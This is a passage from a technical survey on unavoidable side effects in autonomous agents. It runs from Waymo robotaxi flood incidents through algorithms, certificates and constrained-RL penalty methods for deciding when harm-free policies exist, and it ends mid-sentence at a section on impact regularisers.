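Deeper water is harder to deal with, as Waymo's self-driving taxis have shown. Copper Courier's *Waymo drives into flash flood, trapping passengers inside* (2025) reported that one taxi entered a flooded road with strong currents in Scottsdale, Arizona, where its passengers had to wait for rescuers. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, gives Waymo's account of another case. On April 20, 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected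 water that might be too deep to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. Slowing down, which solves the problem in the simulation, was the wrong response here. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because they might slow but not stop at a flooded lane on faster roads. As an interim remedy, it restricted where and when the cars could operate, which reduced the number of trips that might take them onto such a road.

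The restrictions did not keep the cars out of every flood. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* describes an empty Waymo that drove onto a flooded road during storms on May 20. The company then paused its service in several cities. According to the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026), Waymo said that flooding in the city had begun before forecasters issued a flash flood advisory. One passenger told the paper that her taxi tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park. A customer service agent had to reverse it out, and about 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed.

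Stopping can also do harm. *Busy Roadways Clogged as Waymo Becomes Stumped by Small Puddle* (Wilkins) describes a taxi in Austin that stopped at a small puddle and held up traffic. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that on November 18, 2026, another stopped in front of flood water on Oak Street in San Francisco and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere in the city complained that a taxi had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. Waymo then suspended its service in the area, which CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) attributed to heavy rain and local flooding.

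These reports don't show that any of the harm was unavoidable. The woman who filmed the Oak Street taxi complained that it was standing in the shallowest of the flooded lanes. If she was right, a car that could judge the water's depth might have driven slowly through and let the traffic behind it pass.

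## How can an agent find out that no harm-free policy exists?

A side effect is unavoidable only if every policy that completes the task risks causing it, and an agent usually has far too many policies to try one by one. A car that picks one of four directions and one of two speeds in each cell of a 15-by-15 grid has 8²²⁵ deterministic policies, a number with 204 digits. A planner can instead remove the harmful actions from its model and check whether the remaining ones still lead to the goal.

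### Removing the harmful actions

Saisubramanian and colleagues turn this idea into a short algorithm in their 2022 paper. The algorithm takes as inputs the agent's model of the task and the function N, which gives the probability of harm for each action in each state.

1. Solve the task as it stands, and record the value of the best policy from the starting state.
2. In every state, disable the actions for which N is above zero.
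3. Solve the task again with only the actions that remain.
4. If there is a solution, return the difference between the two values. If there is none, return infinity.

On the road network with puddles, disabling fast driving through puddles lengthens the car's fastest trip from 10 units of time to 13, so the algorithm returns a slack of 3. If the car can only drive fast, disabling those moves closes both routes, and the algorithm returns infinity.

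Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that if the harm is avoidable, the result is the smallest slack that avoids it. A harm-free policy can use only actions that survive step 2, so it can't do better than the best policy from step 3, and any smaller slack would rule out every harm-free policy. The proof assumes that N is correct and that the planner solves both problems optimally. A planner that only approximates the best policy may return the wrong slack, and one that fails to find a narrow harmless route may return infinity even though the harm is avoidable.

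Uncertain outcomes make step 4 harder. Suppose a harmless action leads towards the goal nine times out of ten, and otherwise to a state that the agent can leave only by doing harm. With harmful actions removed, the agent can still reach the goal with probability 0.9, but a harm-free policy must complete the task without harm on every trajectory. The planner therefore has to remove any action that might lead to such a state, however unlikely that outcome is, and repeat this until no such actions remain.

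The algorithm also judges each action separately, so it can miss harm that builds up. If it takes ten lorries to wake the residents of a street, no single trip is harmful by itself. A designer can fix this by adding the number of earlier trips to the state, so that N is above zero only for the tenth trip.

An infinite result doesn't tell the user how much slack to allow if the agent goes ahead anyway.

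### Asking the owner what counts as harm

Zhang and colleagues study a robot that knows what its actions change but not which changes its owner minds. It sorts the features of its surroundings, such as the state of a carpet or the position of a box, into free, locked and unknown. Zhang, Durfee and Singh introduced this scheme in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018). The robot may change free features but not locked ones, and it treats unknown features as locked until the owner says otherwise. Zhang and colleagues call a policy safe if it reaches the goal and changes only features that the robot knows to be free.

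To look for a safe policy, the robot solves a linear program, which is an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. The unknowns are numbers x(s, a), the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later visits count for less. The robot maximizes its total reward, Σ x(s, a) R(s, a), under three constraints:

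- Σ x(s′, a′) = γ Σ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) + 1[s′ = s₀] for every state s′, where the left-hand sum runs over the actions a′. The robot can leave a state only as often as it enters it or starts there.
- Σ x(s, a) ≥ d, where the sum covers the goal states. The robot has to reach the goal often enough.
- x(s, a) = 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

The second constraint only approximates completing the task. If moves can fail at random, a policy that reaches the goal on only some trajectories may still meet the threshold d. A policy that always reaches the goal, but by a very long detour, may miss the threshold because of the discount. A designer who wants to determine strictly whether side effects are avoidable has to choose d with both problems in mind.

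The robot first solves the program with all unknown features locked. Any solution is a safe policy. If there is no solution, the robot solves the program again with all unknown features free. If there is still no solution, no answer from the owner could help, so the robot has proved that no safe policy exists. Otherwise it asks about one unknown feature and repeats the process. In the worst case it asks about all of them, and by then it has either found a safe policy or proved that none exists. The robot in the paper reports a negative result to its owner and stops, although whether it should stop is a separate decision.

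### Choosing the questions

To find the features worth asking its owner about, the robot computes its dominating policies. A policy is dominating if it would be the robot's best choice under some combination of the owner's answers. The robot can ignore any feature that no dominating policy changes, and this rules out most features.

The 2018 paper shows how to find these policies without trying every combination of answers. Its example is an earlier version of the building with the switch. With nothing locked, the best policy crosses the carpet, so the carpet goes on the list of relevant features. The robot then locks the carpet and plans again. The new policy moves a box and opens a door, which adds two more features to the list. The robot keeps locking combinations of the listed features and replanning until no new ones appear. This search finds four policies and four relevant features,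 and leaves out a third box and a third door that no best policy would touch. Four features have 16 subsets, but the robot can skip 11 of them because it already knows the best policy for each. In general, the work can still double with each additional relevant feature.

The robot now has a list of the features that each dominating policy changes. In the 2020 version of the building, the list is {carpet}, {door, box 1} and {door, box 2}. If every set on the list contains a locked feature, no safe policy exists. If one did, the best policy for the owner's actual answers would change only free features, and its set of changes would be on the list.

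Conversely, a safe policy exists if every irreducible infeasible set contains a free feature. For this building, those sets are {carpet, door} and {carpet, box 1, box 2}.

Both tests are set-cover problems, in which the aim is to choose as few items as possible so that every set in a collection contains at least one of them. The solver normally picks the items, but here the robot can only choose which feature to ask about, and the owner's answer determines which collection that feature helps to cover. For example, the carpet covers one of the three policies if the owner says it is locked, and both infeasible sets if the owner says it is free.

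Zhang and colleagues also give a formula for computing the infeasible sets, but it is narrower than their definition because it keeps only sets that share exactly one feature with each dominating policy. Suppose there are three routes, which change features {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. By the definition, {1, 2} is an infeasible set, because locking both features blocks every route and freeing either one opens a route, provided that feature 3 is free. The formula excludes {1, 2} because it shares two features with the first route, and it excludes every other set too. A robot that relied on the formula would find no sets to cover and conclude, before asking any questions, that a safe policy exists. Solving the linear program before acting would catch this mistake.

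### A worked example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the choice of questions with their example of two paths to a switch. The upper path changes features {1, 2}, the lower path changes {1, 3}, and the infeasible sets are {1} and {2, 3}. The robot believes that feature 1 is free with probability 0.5, and that features 2 and 3 are each free with probability 0.6.

The best first question is about feature 1. If it is locked, both paths are closed and the robot is finished after one question. If it is free, the robot asks about feature 2. If that is free too, the upper path is safe. Otherwise the robot has to ask about feature 3. The expected number of questions is

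0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7.

A simpler heuristic is to pick the policy most likely to be safe and ask about the feature on it that is most likely to be free. The robot then starts with feature 2. If that is free, it asks about feature 1 and is finished after two questions. If feature 2 is locked, it turns to the lower path and asks about feature 3. It finishes there if feature 3 is also locked, and needs a third question, about feature 1, if it is free. The expected number is

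0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2) = 2.24.

The simple heuristic does worse because it chooses questions only by how likely the answer is to be "yes". It delays asking about feature 1, which is the least likely to be free, even though a "no" would immediately show that no harm-free policy exists.

Zhang and colleagues' set-cover heuristic scores each feature by considering both possible answers. It multiplies the probability that the feature is free by the share of infeasible sets that contain it. It then adds the probability that the feature is locked times the share of dominating policies that change it. Feature 1 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and the other two each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot correctly starts with feature 1.

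This heuristic can still go wrong. Suppose feature 1 is free with probability 0.9, and features 2 and 3 with probability 0.1 each. The heuristic starts with feature 1, which scores 0.55 against 0.5, and needs 2.71 questions on average. But a safe policy is unlikely to exist, and the quickest way to prove this is usually to ask about features 2 and 3. Another heuristic, based on what the paper calls the inverse coverage ratio, takes more computation but accounts for how likely each outcome is. It estimates how many more questions the robot would need after each possible answer, and averages 2.09 questions here.

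### How many questions the robot needed

Zhang and colleagues tested these methods in simulated 6-by-6 grids, running 200 trials for each setting. Each grid had five walls and between 10 and 14 carpets, all placed at random. The robot had to cross from one corner to a switch in the opposite corner without knowing which carpets it was allowed to dirty.

The paper compares the heuristics with an exact method that works out the best question for every possible state of the robot's knowledge. Each relevant carpet can be free, locked or unknown, so 14 relevant carpets would give 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, states. With 14 carpets, the exact method took about 41 seconds per question. Both main heuristics came close to the optimal number of questions with much less computation. The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic came closer than the set-cover heuristic and took only slightly longer.

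The researchers then kept the number of carpets at 14 and varied how likely the owner was to permit dirt. A version of the set-cover heuristic that tried only to establish that a safe policy exists did well when permission was likely, and one that tried only to rule out a safe policy did well when permission was unlikely. The two main heuristics did well across the whole range. This matters because a robot that needs to ask the owner probably doesn't know which outcome to expect.

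On 10-by-10 grids with 40 carpets and 20 walls, finding the best questions exactly took too much computation. Instead, the robot spent up to five seconds finding as many dominating policies and infeasible sets as it could, then chose a question from these possibly incomplete lists. Zhang and colleagues compared the robot with an oracle that already knew the owner's answers and asked only the questions needed to confirm the outcome. No real robot could match the oracle, but the inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic again came closest.

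Incomplete lists can lead to poor questions but not to a false proof, because the robot on the larger grids used the linear program to decide when to stop. The robot also assumes that the owner's answers are independent, although someone who minds dirt on one carpet probably minds it on the next. This assumption may make the robot ask more questions than it needs to, but it can't lead to a false proof either, because the linear program uses only answers that the owner has given.

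The proof holds only if the owner's answers are right and the features mean the same thing to the robot and the owner. The experiments simulated the owner, so they show how many questions a robot needs to ask, but not whether people would answer reliably.

### A proof that others can check

A user can confirm that a harm-free policy exists by examining it, but if a planner reports that none exists, there is nothing to examine, and the user may not want to trust the planner's code. The user can instead check the claim with a Farkas certificate, which Funke, Jantsch and Baier introduced in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (2019). These certificates rest on Farkas' lemma, which is roughly that if a system of linear inequalities has no solution, the inequalities can always be combined into an obvious contradiction. The numbers used to combine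 them serve as the proof.

For an MDP, a certificate can prove an upper limit on the probability that any policy reaches the goal. If that limit is below 1 when the harmful actions are disabled, no harm-free policy is certain to reach the goal.

In the example of the car that can only drive fast, the planner disables the moves that splash, then writes 1 on every cell from which the car can still reach its destination and 0 on every other cell. To confirm that no harm-free policy exists, a user can check that the starting cell has a 0 and that no permitted move goes from a 0 to a 1. This check takes a single pass through the list of moves, however many policies there are. If moves have uncertain results, the numbers can lie between 0 and 1, and the user checks that no permitted move leads, on average, to a higher number than the current cell's.

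*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends the method to tasks with several goals and covers claims about every policy. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares Farkas certificates, which concern one starting state, with fixed-point certificates, which give limits for every state. The latter would help an agent that might make a harm unavoidable partway through its task.

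### When the model is wrong

A certificate can show that the planner calculated correctly, but not that its model is right. N is especially likely to contain errors because an agent often has to learn it from people.

Saisubramanian and colleagues test several kinds of human feedback, some of which would give the algorithm false information. In one, a person watches the agent, stops it before an unacceptable action and names a better one. The agent then treats every other action in that state as harmful. This may rule out harmless actions and make avoidable harm look unavoidable. If every action in a state does harm, the person names the least harmful one, and the agent records it as harmless. The algorithm could then return a finite slack even though the harm is unavoidable. Feedback in which the person objects only to severe harm has a similar effect, because the agent never learns about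 mild harm.

*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) suggests that, for agents that learn from demonstrations, learning the constraints from data may make it more likely that no policy satisfies them all.

An agent can also wrongly find that no harm-free policy exists if its state representation lacks relevant features. In one experiment, Saisubramanian and colleagues withheld the floor type from the box-pushing robot, so it could predict harm only from whether it was pushing the box. Such a robot may conclude that pushing is harmful everywhere. If it then disabled pushing, it could not move the box at all, and the algorithm would return infinity even in a room with a harmless path.

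The car that can't tell a puddle from dry road would make a smaller mistake, since it can still arrive by driving slowly all the way. The algorithm would return a slack of 10 when 3 is enough, and a passenger who refused a delay of 10 units might accept harm that a delay of 3 would have prevented.

Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that an agent with missing features may receive conflicting feedback about the same action in what it takes to be the same state. A designer could treat such conflicts as a warning that features are missing. If a person objects to pushing the box only some of the time, the robot probably needs a better description of the floor before anyone concludes that the harm is unavoidable.

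### Failing to find a policy

Many agents learn by trial and error, without a model to plan with. If such an agent keeps causing harm, that may be because every policy causes harm, or because the agent hasn't found one that doesn't.

In *SafeExplorer*, for example, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained three simulated walking robots with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two standard methods for learning under constraints. They allowed an average of 0.05 falls per episode.

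| Robot | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Within the limit of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.007 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Ant | 0.103 | 0.326 | No |
| Go1 | 0.956 | 0.377 | No |

By the end of training, CPO still let the Go1, a four-legged robot, fall about 19 times as often as the limit allowed, but this doesn't show that the limit was impossible to meet. Daneshmand and colleagues also trained the Go1 with their own method, in which a separate recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region. With this method, the robot fell about 830 times in 16 million steps. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so it averaged at most about 0.05 falls per episode over the whole of training. The two controllers together form a single policy, so there was a policy close to the limit that CPO didn't find.

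Theoretical work on learning under constraints often assumes that a suitable policy exists. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts the standard Slater condition, which requires some policy to stay strictly below the limit on harm. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise assumes policies that stay below the limit by some margin, and uses them to show that the safety constraint remains satisfiable throughout learning. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), the number of training episodes that guarantees a policy with no violations grows with 1/ζ², where ζ measures this margin. If the limit is zero harm, no policy can have a margin, because the probability of harm can't be negative. Such guarantees therefore don't cover the search for a harm-free policy, even when one exists.

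Other recent methods try to learn where safety is possible. *FAITH* (2026) uses a function h(s) that is positive in unsafe states, and defines

V*(s) = min_π max_t h(s_t),

the worst moment on the trajectory from s under the policy that keeps that moment as mild as possible. If V*(s) is zero or less, some policy can stay safe from s onwards. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses the same kind of function and gives the agent a different objective in states where no policy can stay safe, which is to keep future violations as small as possible.

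Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, apply the idea to harm that adds up over time. Their method learns the lowest total harm the agent can expect after each action, and rules out actions for which this total exceeds the amount still allowed. If no action remains, no policy can be expected to stay within the allowed amount from that state. When that amount is zero, this comes close to a test for unavoidable harm, but it has three problems.

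The test doesn't measure whether the agent completes its task, so a parked car always passes unless the designer counts failing to arrive as a cost. The designer would also have to choose how small a cost to treat as zero, because the costs are learned estimates and are rarely exactly zero, even for a harmless action. The method learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and avoids evaluating actions that the records don't contain. Brahmanage and Kumar use it to steer ships through the Singapore Strait, based on the tracks of past voyages. If no captain in the records tried a particular harmless manoeuvre, the method can't use that manoeuvre to show that the harm is avoidable.

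*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for certifying with high probability that a particular policy will stay safe for a set number of steps, even if nobody knows exactly how the environment behaves. If one policy fails the test, another might still pass.

More data doesn't always answer this question. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) study whether an agent can establish from experience alone that a policy is certain to reach its goal. In their main example, the agent waits in a state that it leaves for the goal with a small probability ε at each step. It is certain to reach the goal eventually, but until it does, its experience is identical to that of an agent that can never leave. If ε is 0.001, the agent needs about 3,000 steps for a 95% chance of reaching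 the goal, and if ε is one in a million, it needs about 3 million. Akshay and colleagues prove that no sample size calculated only from the number of states, the number of actions and the required confidence is always enough.

This result concerns one fixed policy, but it also applies to the search for a harm-free one. If an environment offers only one action in each state, there is only one policy, so asking whether that policy reaches the goal is the same as asking whether any policy does. An agent might therefore wrongly report that it has no harmless route if it has never seen a rare event that would open one. It might also wrongly report that a route is harmless. A car that has driven slowly through a puddle a thousand times without splashing anyone may still have a small chance of doing so, which would make the harm unavoidable under the strict definition.

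This obstacle disappears if the agent knows a lower bound on every nonzero probability. If every possible outcome of an action has at least a 1 in 100 chance, the agent has a 95% chance of seeing any given outcome within about 300 tries. Akshay and colleagues show that such a bound makes it possible to learn a valid certificate, although the number of samples their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of steps to the goal. A designer can usually supply the bound for a simulated grid, but nobody knows it for a real street.

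## Why do penalties and hard constraints behave differently when every policy does harm?

A designer can reduce the harm an agent does by limiting it with a hard constraint or by penalizing it. When some policy completes the task harmlessly, a limit of zero and a large enough penalty usually lead to the same behaviour. When every policy does harm, no policy meets a limit of zero. With a penalty, the agent can still rank the policies, but a large penalty can make it refuse the task.

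### A limit that no policy can meet

The standard model for limits is the constrained MDP, which adds a penalty for each action in each state (most papers call it a cost). As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it, the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total penalty and d is the limit.

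On the road network with puddles, the car that can only drive fast incurs a penalty of 20 on route A, which takes 10 units of time, and 5 on route B, which takes 14. If d, the limit on the expected penalty, is 20, the best policy is route A. If d is 5, only route B qualifies. If d is below 5, no policy that reaches the destination qualifies, so the problem has no solution. The expected penalty is zero only if the probability of harm is zero, so the problem with d set to zero has a solution exactly when the harm is avoidable.

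When the limit is between 5 and 20, the best policy chooses between the routes at random. Roy, Girgis and colleagues note in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that constrained problems sometimes require such policies. With a limit of 10, the car can take route A with probability 1/3 and route B otherwise, for an expected penalty of 10 and an expected time of about 12.7. On average, one trip in three then incurs a penalty of 20, twice the limit.

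*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this weakness by converting the overall budget into a threshold for each action, based on the remaining budget and steps. This makes isolated harmful actions less likely, but it doesn't help when no policy can meet the limit. With a budget of zero, the fast car would still have no permitted way across a puddle.

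A similar problem arises over many trips. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes soft violation, in which good episodes offset bad ones, from hard violation, which counts only the excesses. If the car has a limit of 10 and takes route A on every third trip, its soft violation over three trips is (20 − 10) + 2 × (5 − 10) = 0, while its hard violation is 10. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2025), Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues object to such offsetting because avoiding a collision doesn't undo an earlier crash.

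With a limit of zero, no trip can make up for a violation on another, since no trip can have a penalty below zero. The fast car exceeds the limit by at least 5 on every trip, so after 100 trips its total violation is at least 500, however well it has learned. The algorithms of Stradi and colleagues keep the total violation growing more slowly than the number of episodes, so the researchers have to assume that some policy meets the constraints.

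To meet the constraints in every episode, Stradi and colleagues also assume that the agent knows beforehand a policy that stays strictly below the limits. They consider this realistic because designers often have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. If the designer lets the fast car stay at home, a limit of zero can be met again, but only by staying at home, which doesn't complete the task.

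### A price on harm

Scalarisation combines task performance and harm into one number, here travel time plus w times the penalty, where w is a weight the designer chooses. For the fast car, the total is 10 + 20w on route A and 14 + 5w on route B. These are equal at w = 4/15, or about 0.27. Above that, route B has the lower total, so the car takes it. Suppose the total for not travelling is 30. Route B is then better than not travelling until w reaches 3.2, where 14 + 5w equals 30.

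| Weight | Car that can only drive fast | Car that can slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Route A | Route A, fast all the way |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Route A | Route A, slow beside the pedestrian |
| 0.2 to 4/15 | Route A | Route A, slow at all three puddles |
| 4/15 to 3.2 | Route B | Route A, slow at all three puddles |
| Above 3.2 | Stays at home | Route A, slow at all three puddles |

If the car can slow down, doing so at a puddle adds one unit of time. With a penalty weight of w, slowing is worthwhile beside the pedestrian once 10w exceeds 1, and at the other two puddles once 5w exceeds 1. Above a weight of 0.2, the car arrives in 13 units of time with a penalty of zero, so raising the weight further changes nothing.

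Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Safe Value Functions*. If an agent starts where failure is avoidable, some finite penalty makes its optimal policy the best of the safe policies, and "larger penalties do not harm optimality". Their proof covers systems in which each action has only one possible outcome. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the work to agents that also receive a reward for varying their actions, a common aid to learning. For these agents, a large enough penalty guarantees safety only to within a tolerance δ, which the designer can make as small as desired.

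So a designer who is unsure of the right weight can, in theory, choose a very high one when harm is avoidable, but when harm is unavoidable, a very high weight keeps the agent from doing its task. With a weight of 10, for example, the fast car would behave perfectly in a town with a dry road but stay parked in a town without one. A designer who had tested it only in the first town might not expect this.

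It takes a higher weight to make the car stay at home if the harm is only a small risk. Suppose that driving slowly through a puddle still splashes with probability 0.1. The careful car's least harmful option is to drive slowly on route B, at a cost of 15 + 0.5w, so it stays at home only if w exceeds 30. The weighted penalty is smaller for a one-in-ten chance of a splash than for a certain one, whereas a limit of zero rules out both.

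In practice, a high penalty weight can cause problems even when harm is avoidable. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty may make an agent explore poorly or make its calculations unstable. Roy and colleagues trained a simulated video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying out of lava 99% of the time. They tried 49 combinations of weights for the two requirements, and only two produced a character that met both and navigated well. When they added a third requirement, not to run out of energy, none of the 343 combinations they tried produced a character that met all three and navigated well.

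### An algorithm that keeps raising the price

Many algorithms for constrained problems avoid this search by adjusting the weight during training. They replace the constrained problem with

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where the weight λ is known as a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ, which rises when the penalty exceeds the limit and falls when it is below.

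Suppose the limit and the starting value of λ are both zero, and each update raises λ by 0.02 per unit of penalty. Both cars start by driving fast on route A, with a penalty of 20, so λ rises to 0.4 for each. The car that can slow down then does so at every puddle, its penalty falls to zero, and its λ stays at 0.4. The car that cannot slow down switches to route B, where its penalty of 5 raises λ by 0.1 per update. After 30 updates in total, its λ is 3.3 and it stays at home. If it has to travel, its λ rises indefinitely.

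*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) proves that the multiplier goes to infinity when no policy can satisfy the constraint. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that, in states where this happens, the reward drops out of the agent's objective, leaving only the violation. This would be sensible for a car that has to reach its destination, because the car would pick the least harmful route. But most learning agents can fail to complete their task, and they need the reward as an incentive to attempt it.

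Roy and colleagues tested a learning algorithm on an impossible limit by requiring their character never to touch the ground for 7.5 million steps, then replacing this with a requirement it could meet. The multiplier, which sets the weight on the constraint, kept growing, the agent's estimates of future reward diverged, and its performance collapsed. A second version remained stable because it scaled the weights on the constraints and the task to add up to one. Scaling doesn't make the limit achievable, though, and as the weight on the constraints grows, the weight on the task shrinks. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the agent little room to improve at the task while it is still searching for a policy that meets the constraints.

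An agent may also give up on a task that it could have done harmlessly. When Roy and colleagues trained their character under five constraints at once, it learned to obey them all but failed entirely at navigation. After they added a sixth constraint, that it reach its goal in 99% of episodes, it learned to satisfy all six. Neglect of the task is therefore poor evidence that harm is unavoidable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a "uselessly conservative" policy among the common failures of safe learning and gives two likely causes, a multiplier that is too large and an overestimate of the risk. Unavoidable harm can also make a policy this conservative, even when the estimate of risk is accurate.

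### Harm that every route shares

Suppose both roads to the destination cross a flooded bridge, where any car adds 8 to its penalty. For the fast car, the total is now 10 + 28w for route A and 14 + 13w for route B. The car still switches from A to B at w = 4/15, because the bridge adds 8w to both routes. But it now stays at home once w exceeds 16/13, or about 1.2, instead of 3.2.

If every policy causes the same amount of a harm, that harm doesn't affect which policy is best unless the agent can also refuse the task. A designer can therefore leave the harm out of the model if the agent only has to choose a route. If the agent also has to decide whether to go at all, leaving the harm out makes the agent too willing to go.

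The same principle helps explain a result in the box-pushing experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues. In one form of feedback, a person disapproves of every harmful action, and the robot gives all of them the same penalty. This worked well when some path avoided the surface that the box would dirty, but less well when every path crossed it. The robot then needed to tell mild harm from severe harm, but it could only count harmful moves. Labels that only separate harmful actions from harmless ones are much less useful when every policy includes harmful actions.

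### Choosing the least bad outcome

Sometimes no policy can satisfy a constraint because the constraint was poorly designed. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a car whose constraint looks only one step ahead. The car obeys it until it can no longer brake in time. A constraint that looks further ahead can prevent this. But if every route has a puddle, looking further ahead doesn't help, and the designer has to allow some harm.

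The simplest remedy is to relax the limit, but the designer has to know by how much. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* analyses an algorithm that uses a limit of b + τ, slightly above the stated limit b. This relaxation is suited to problems where some policy can meet the original limit. For the fast car with a limit of zero, it would help only if τ were at least 5. A planner can first find the minimum penalty over all policies that complete the task, then use that minimum as the limit.

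Minimum-violation planning builds this step into the objective by looking for the plan that breaks the rules least. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a version developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. This version has "no concept of infeasibility", because a car on the road has to do something even when every possible outcome is terrible.

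In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more. Censi and colleagues prefer to score speeding by the time spent above the limit. If every breach scored 1, a car that had to speed for a moment would have no reason to slow down again. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car will at least brake if it can't avoid hitting someone.

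The designer then ranks the rules by priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-priority rule. The ranking can be partial, which leaves some pairs of outcomes incomparable. If the ranking is complete, the car compares outcomes on the top rule, uses the next rule to break ties, and so on.

The outcome depends largely on which rules the designer ranks highest. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle in its lane, and swerving would take it into an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook puts avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault above avoiding those that others cause, so the car hits the obstacle. They also simulated an unavoidable collision between the car and approaching traffic, and the car took a different path depending on whether the rulebook made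 this distinction. A rule about fault is useful to a manufacturer worried about liability, but it could lead a car to choose a worse crash for which someone else is to blame.

Ranking also determines whether an agent refuses the task. If "splash nothing" ranks above "reach the destination", the fast car does not make the trip, even if the splash would be slight. If the order is reversed, it makes the trip however much harm it does. The designer has no weight to tune, but there is also no level of harm that rules out the trip unless the designer adds one, for example by allowing some slack.

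Later work applied the idea to motion planning. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car that strays one metre into the next lane violates the lane-keeping rule by one metre. The planner in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) follows six ranked rules, with collision avoidance at the top and speed limits at the bottom. If changing lanes is the only way to avoid a crash, the car crosses the dashed line. If stopping would also avoid the crash, the car stops and breaks the minimum speed rule instead.

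### The price of giving up

A closely related problem arose earlier in research on shortest paths. In a standard shortest-path problem, the agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost, and at least one policy is certain to reach it. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) dropped that guarantee in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*. A dead end is a state from which the agent can't reach the goal, such as the bottom of a staircase for a robot that has fallen down it. If every policy risks a dead end, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so the agent can't use expected cost to tell good policies from bad ones.

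One remedy is to charge a finite cost D for a dead end. Done naively, this can make a state with some hope look worse than one with none. Suppose that D is 30 and that an agent's only action costs 3.1, with a 10% chance of reaching the goal and a 90% chance of a dead end. The expected cost is 3.1 + 0.9 × 30 = 30.1, which is more than the cost of a dead end itself. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent pay D and give up whenever the expected cost of continuing is at least D:

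J(s) = min{D, min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)]},

where C(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s, and J(s) is the lowest expected cost from s.

The fast car follows this rule when it stays at home. D is the penalty for not travelling, and the trip's total of 14 + 5w includes the weighted penalty for harm. The car gives up when that total reaches D, at w = (D − 14)/5, so doubling D from 30 to 60 raises the threshold from 3.2 to 9.2. An agent's willingness to do harm therefore depends as much on the penalty for abandoning the task as on the penalty for the harm, and a designer who sets only the harm penalty has not fully determined what the agent will do.

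For some failures, no finite penalty seems right. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Mount Everest, where a dead end means a climber's death. If the penalty D is infinite, their agent first maximises its probability of reaching the goal, then picks the lowest-cost policy among those that achieve this maximum. They prove that a large enough finite D leads to the same policies. On 21 benchmark problems, most of which had unavoidable dead ends, a D of 500 was always enough, and solving the finite version was at least ten times as fast.

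If the penalty D is too low, the agent may be indifferent between actions with very different risks. In one of the paper's examples, D is 4. One action costs 1 and fails half the time, for an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. Another costs 3 and never fails. Because the expected costs are equal, the agent may pick either action.

These results don't apply directly to side effects, because a dead end is a failure of the agent's own task, whereas a side effect harms somebody else. The two coincide in the Everest example, but avoiding one can conflict with avoiding the other for the car. An infinite penalty for failing to arrive would make it drive through any number of puddles next to pedestrians. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) continues this line of work and distinguishes states where every policy is bound to fail from states where only some are.

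### Penalties for changing the surroundings

The methods so far need someone to specify which effects are harmful. Impact regularisers try to do without this, by penalising an agent for changing its surroundings at all. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form as

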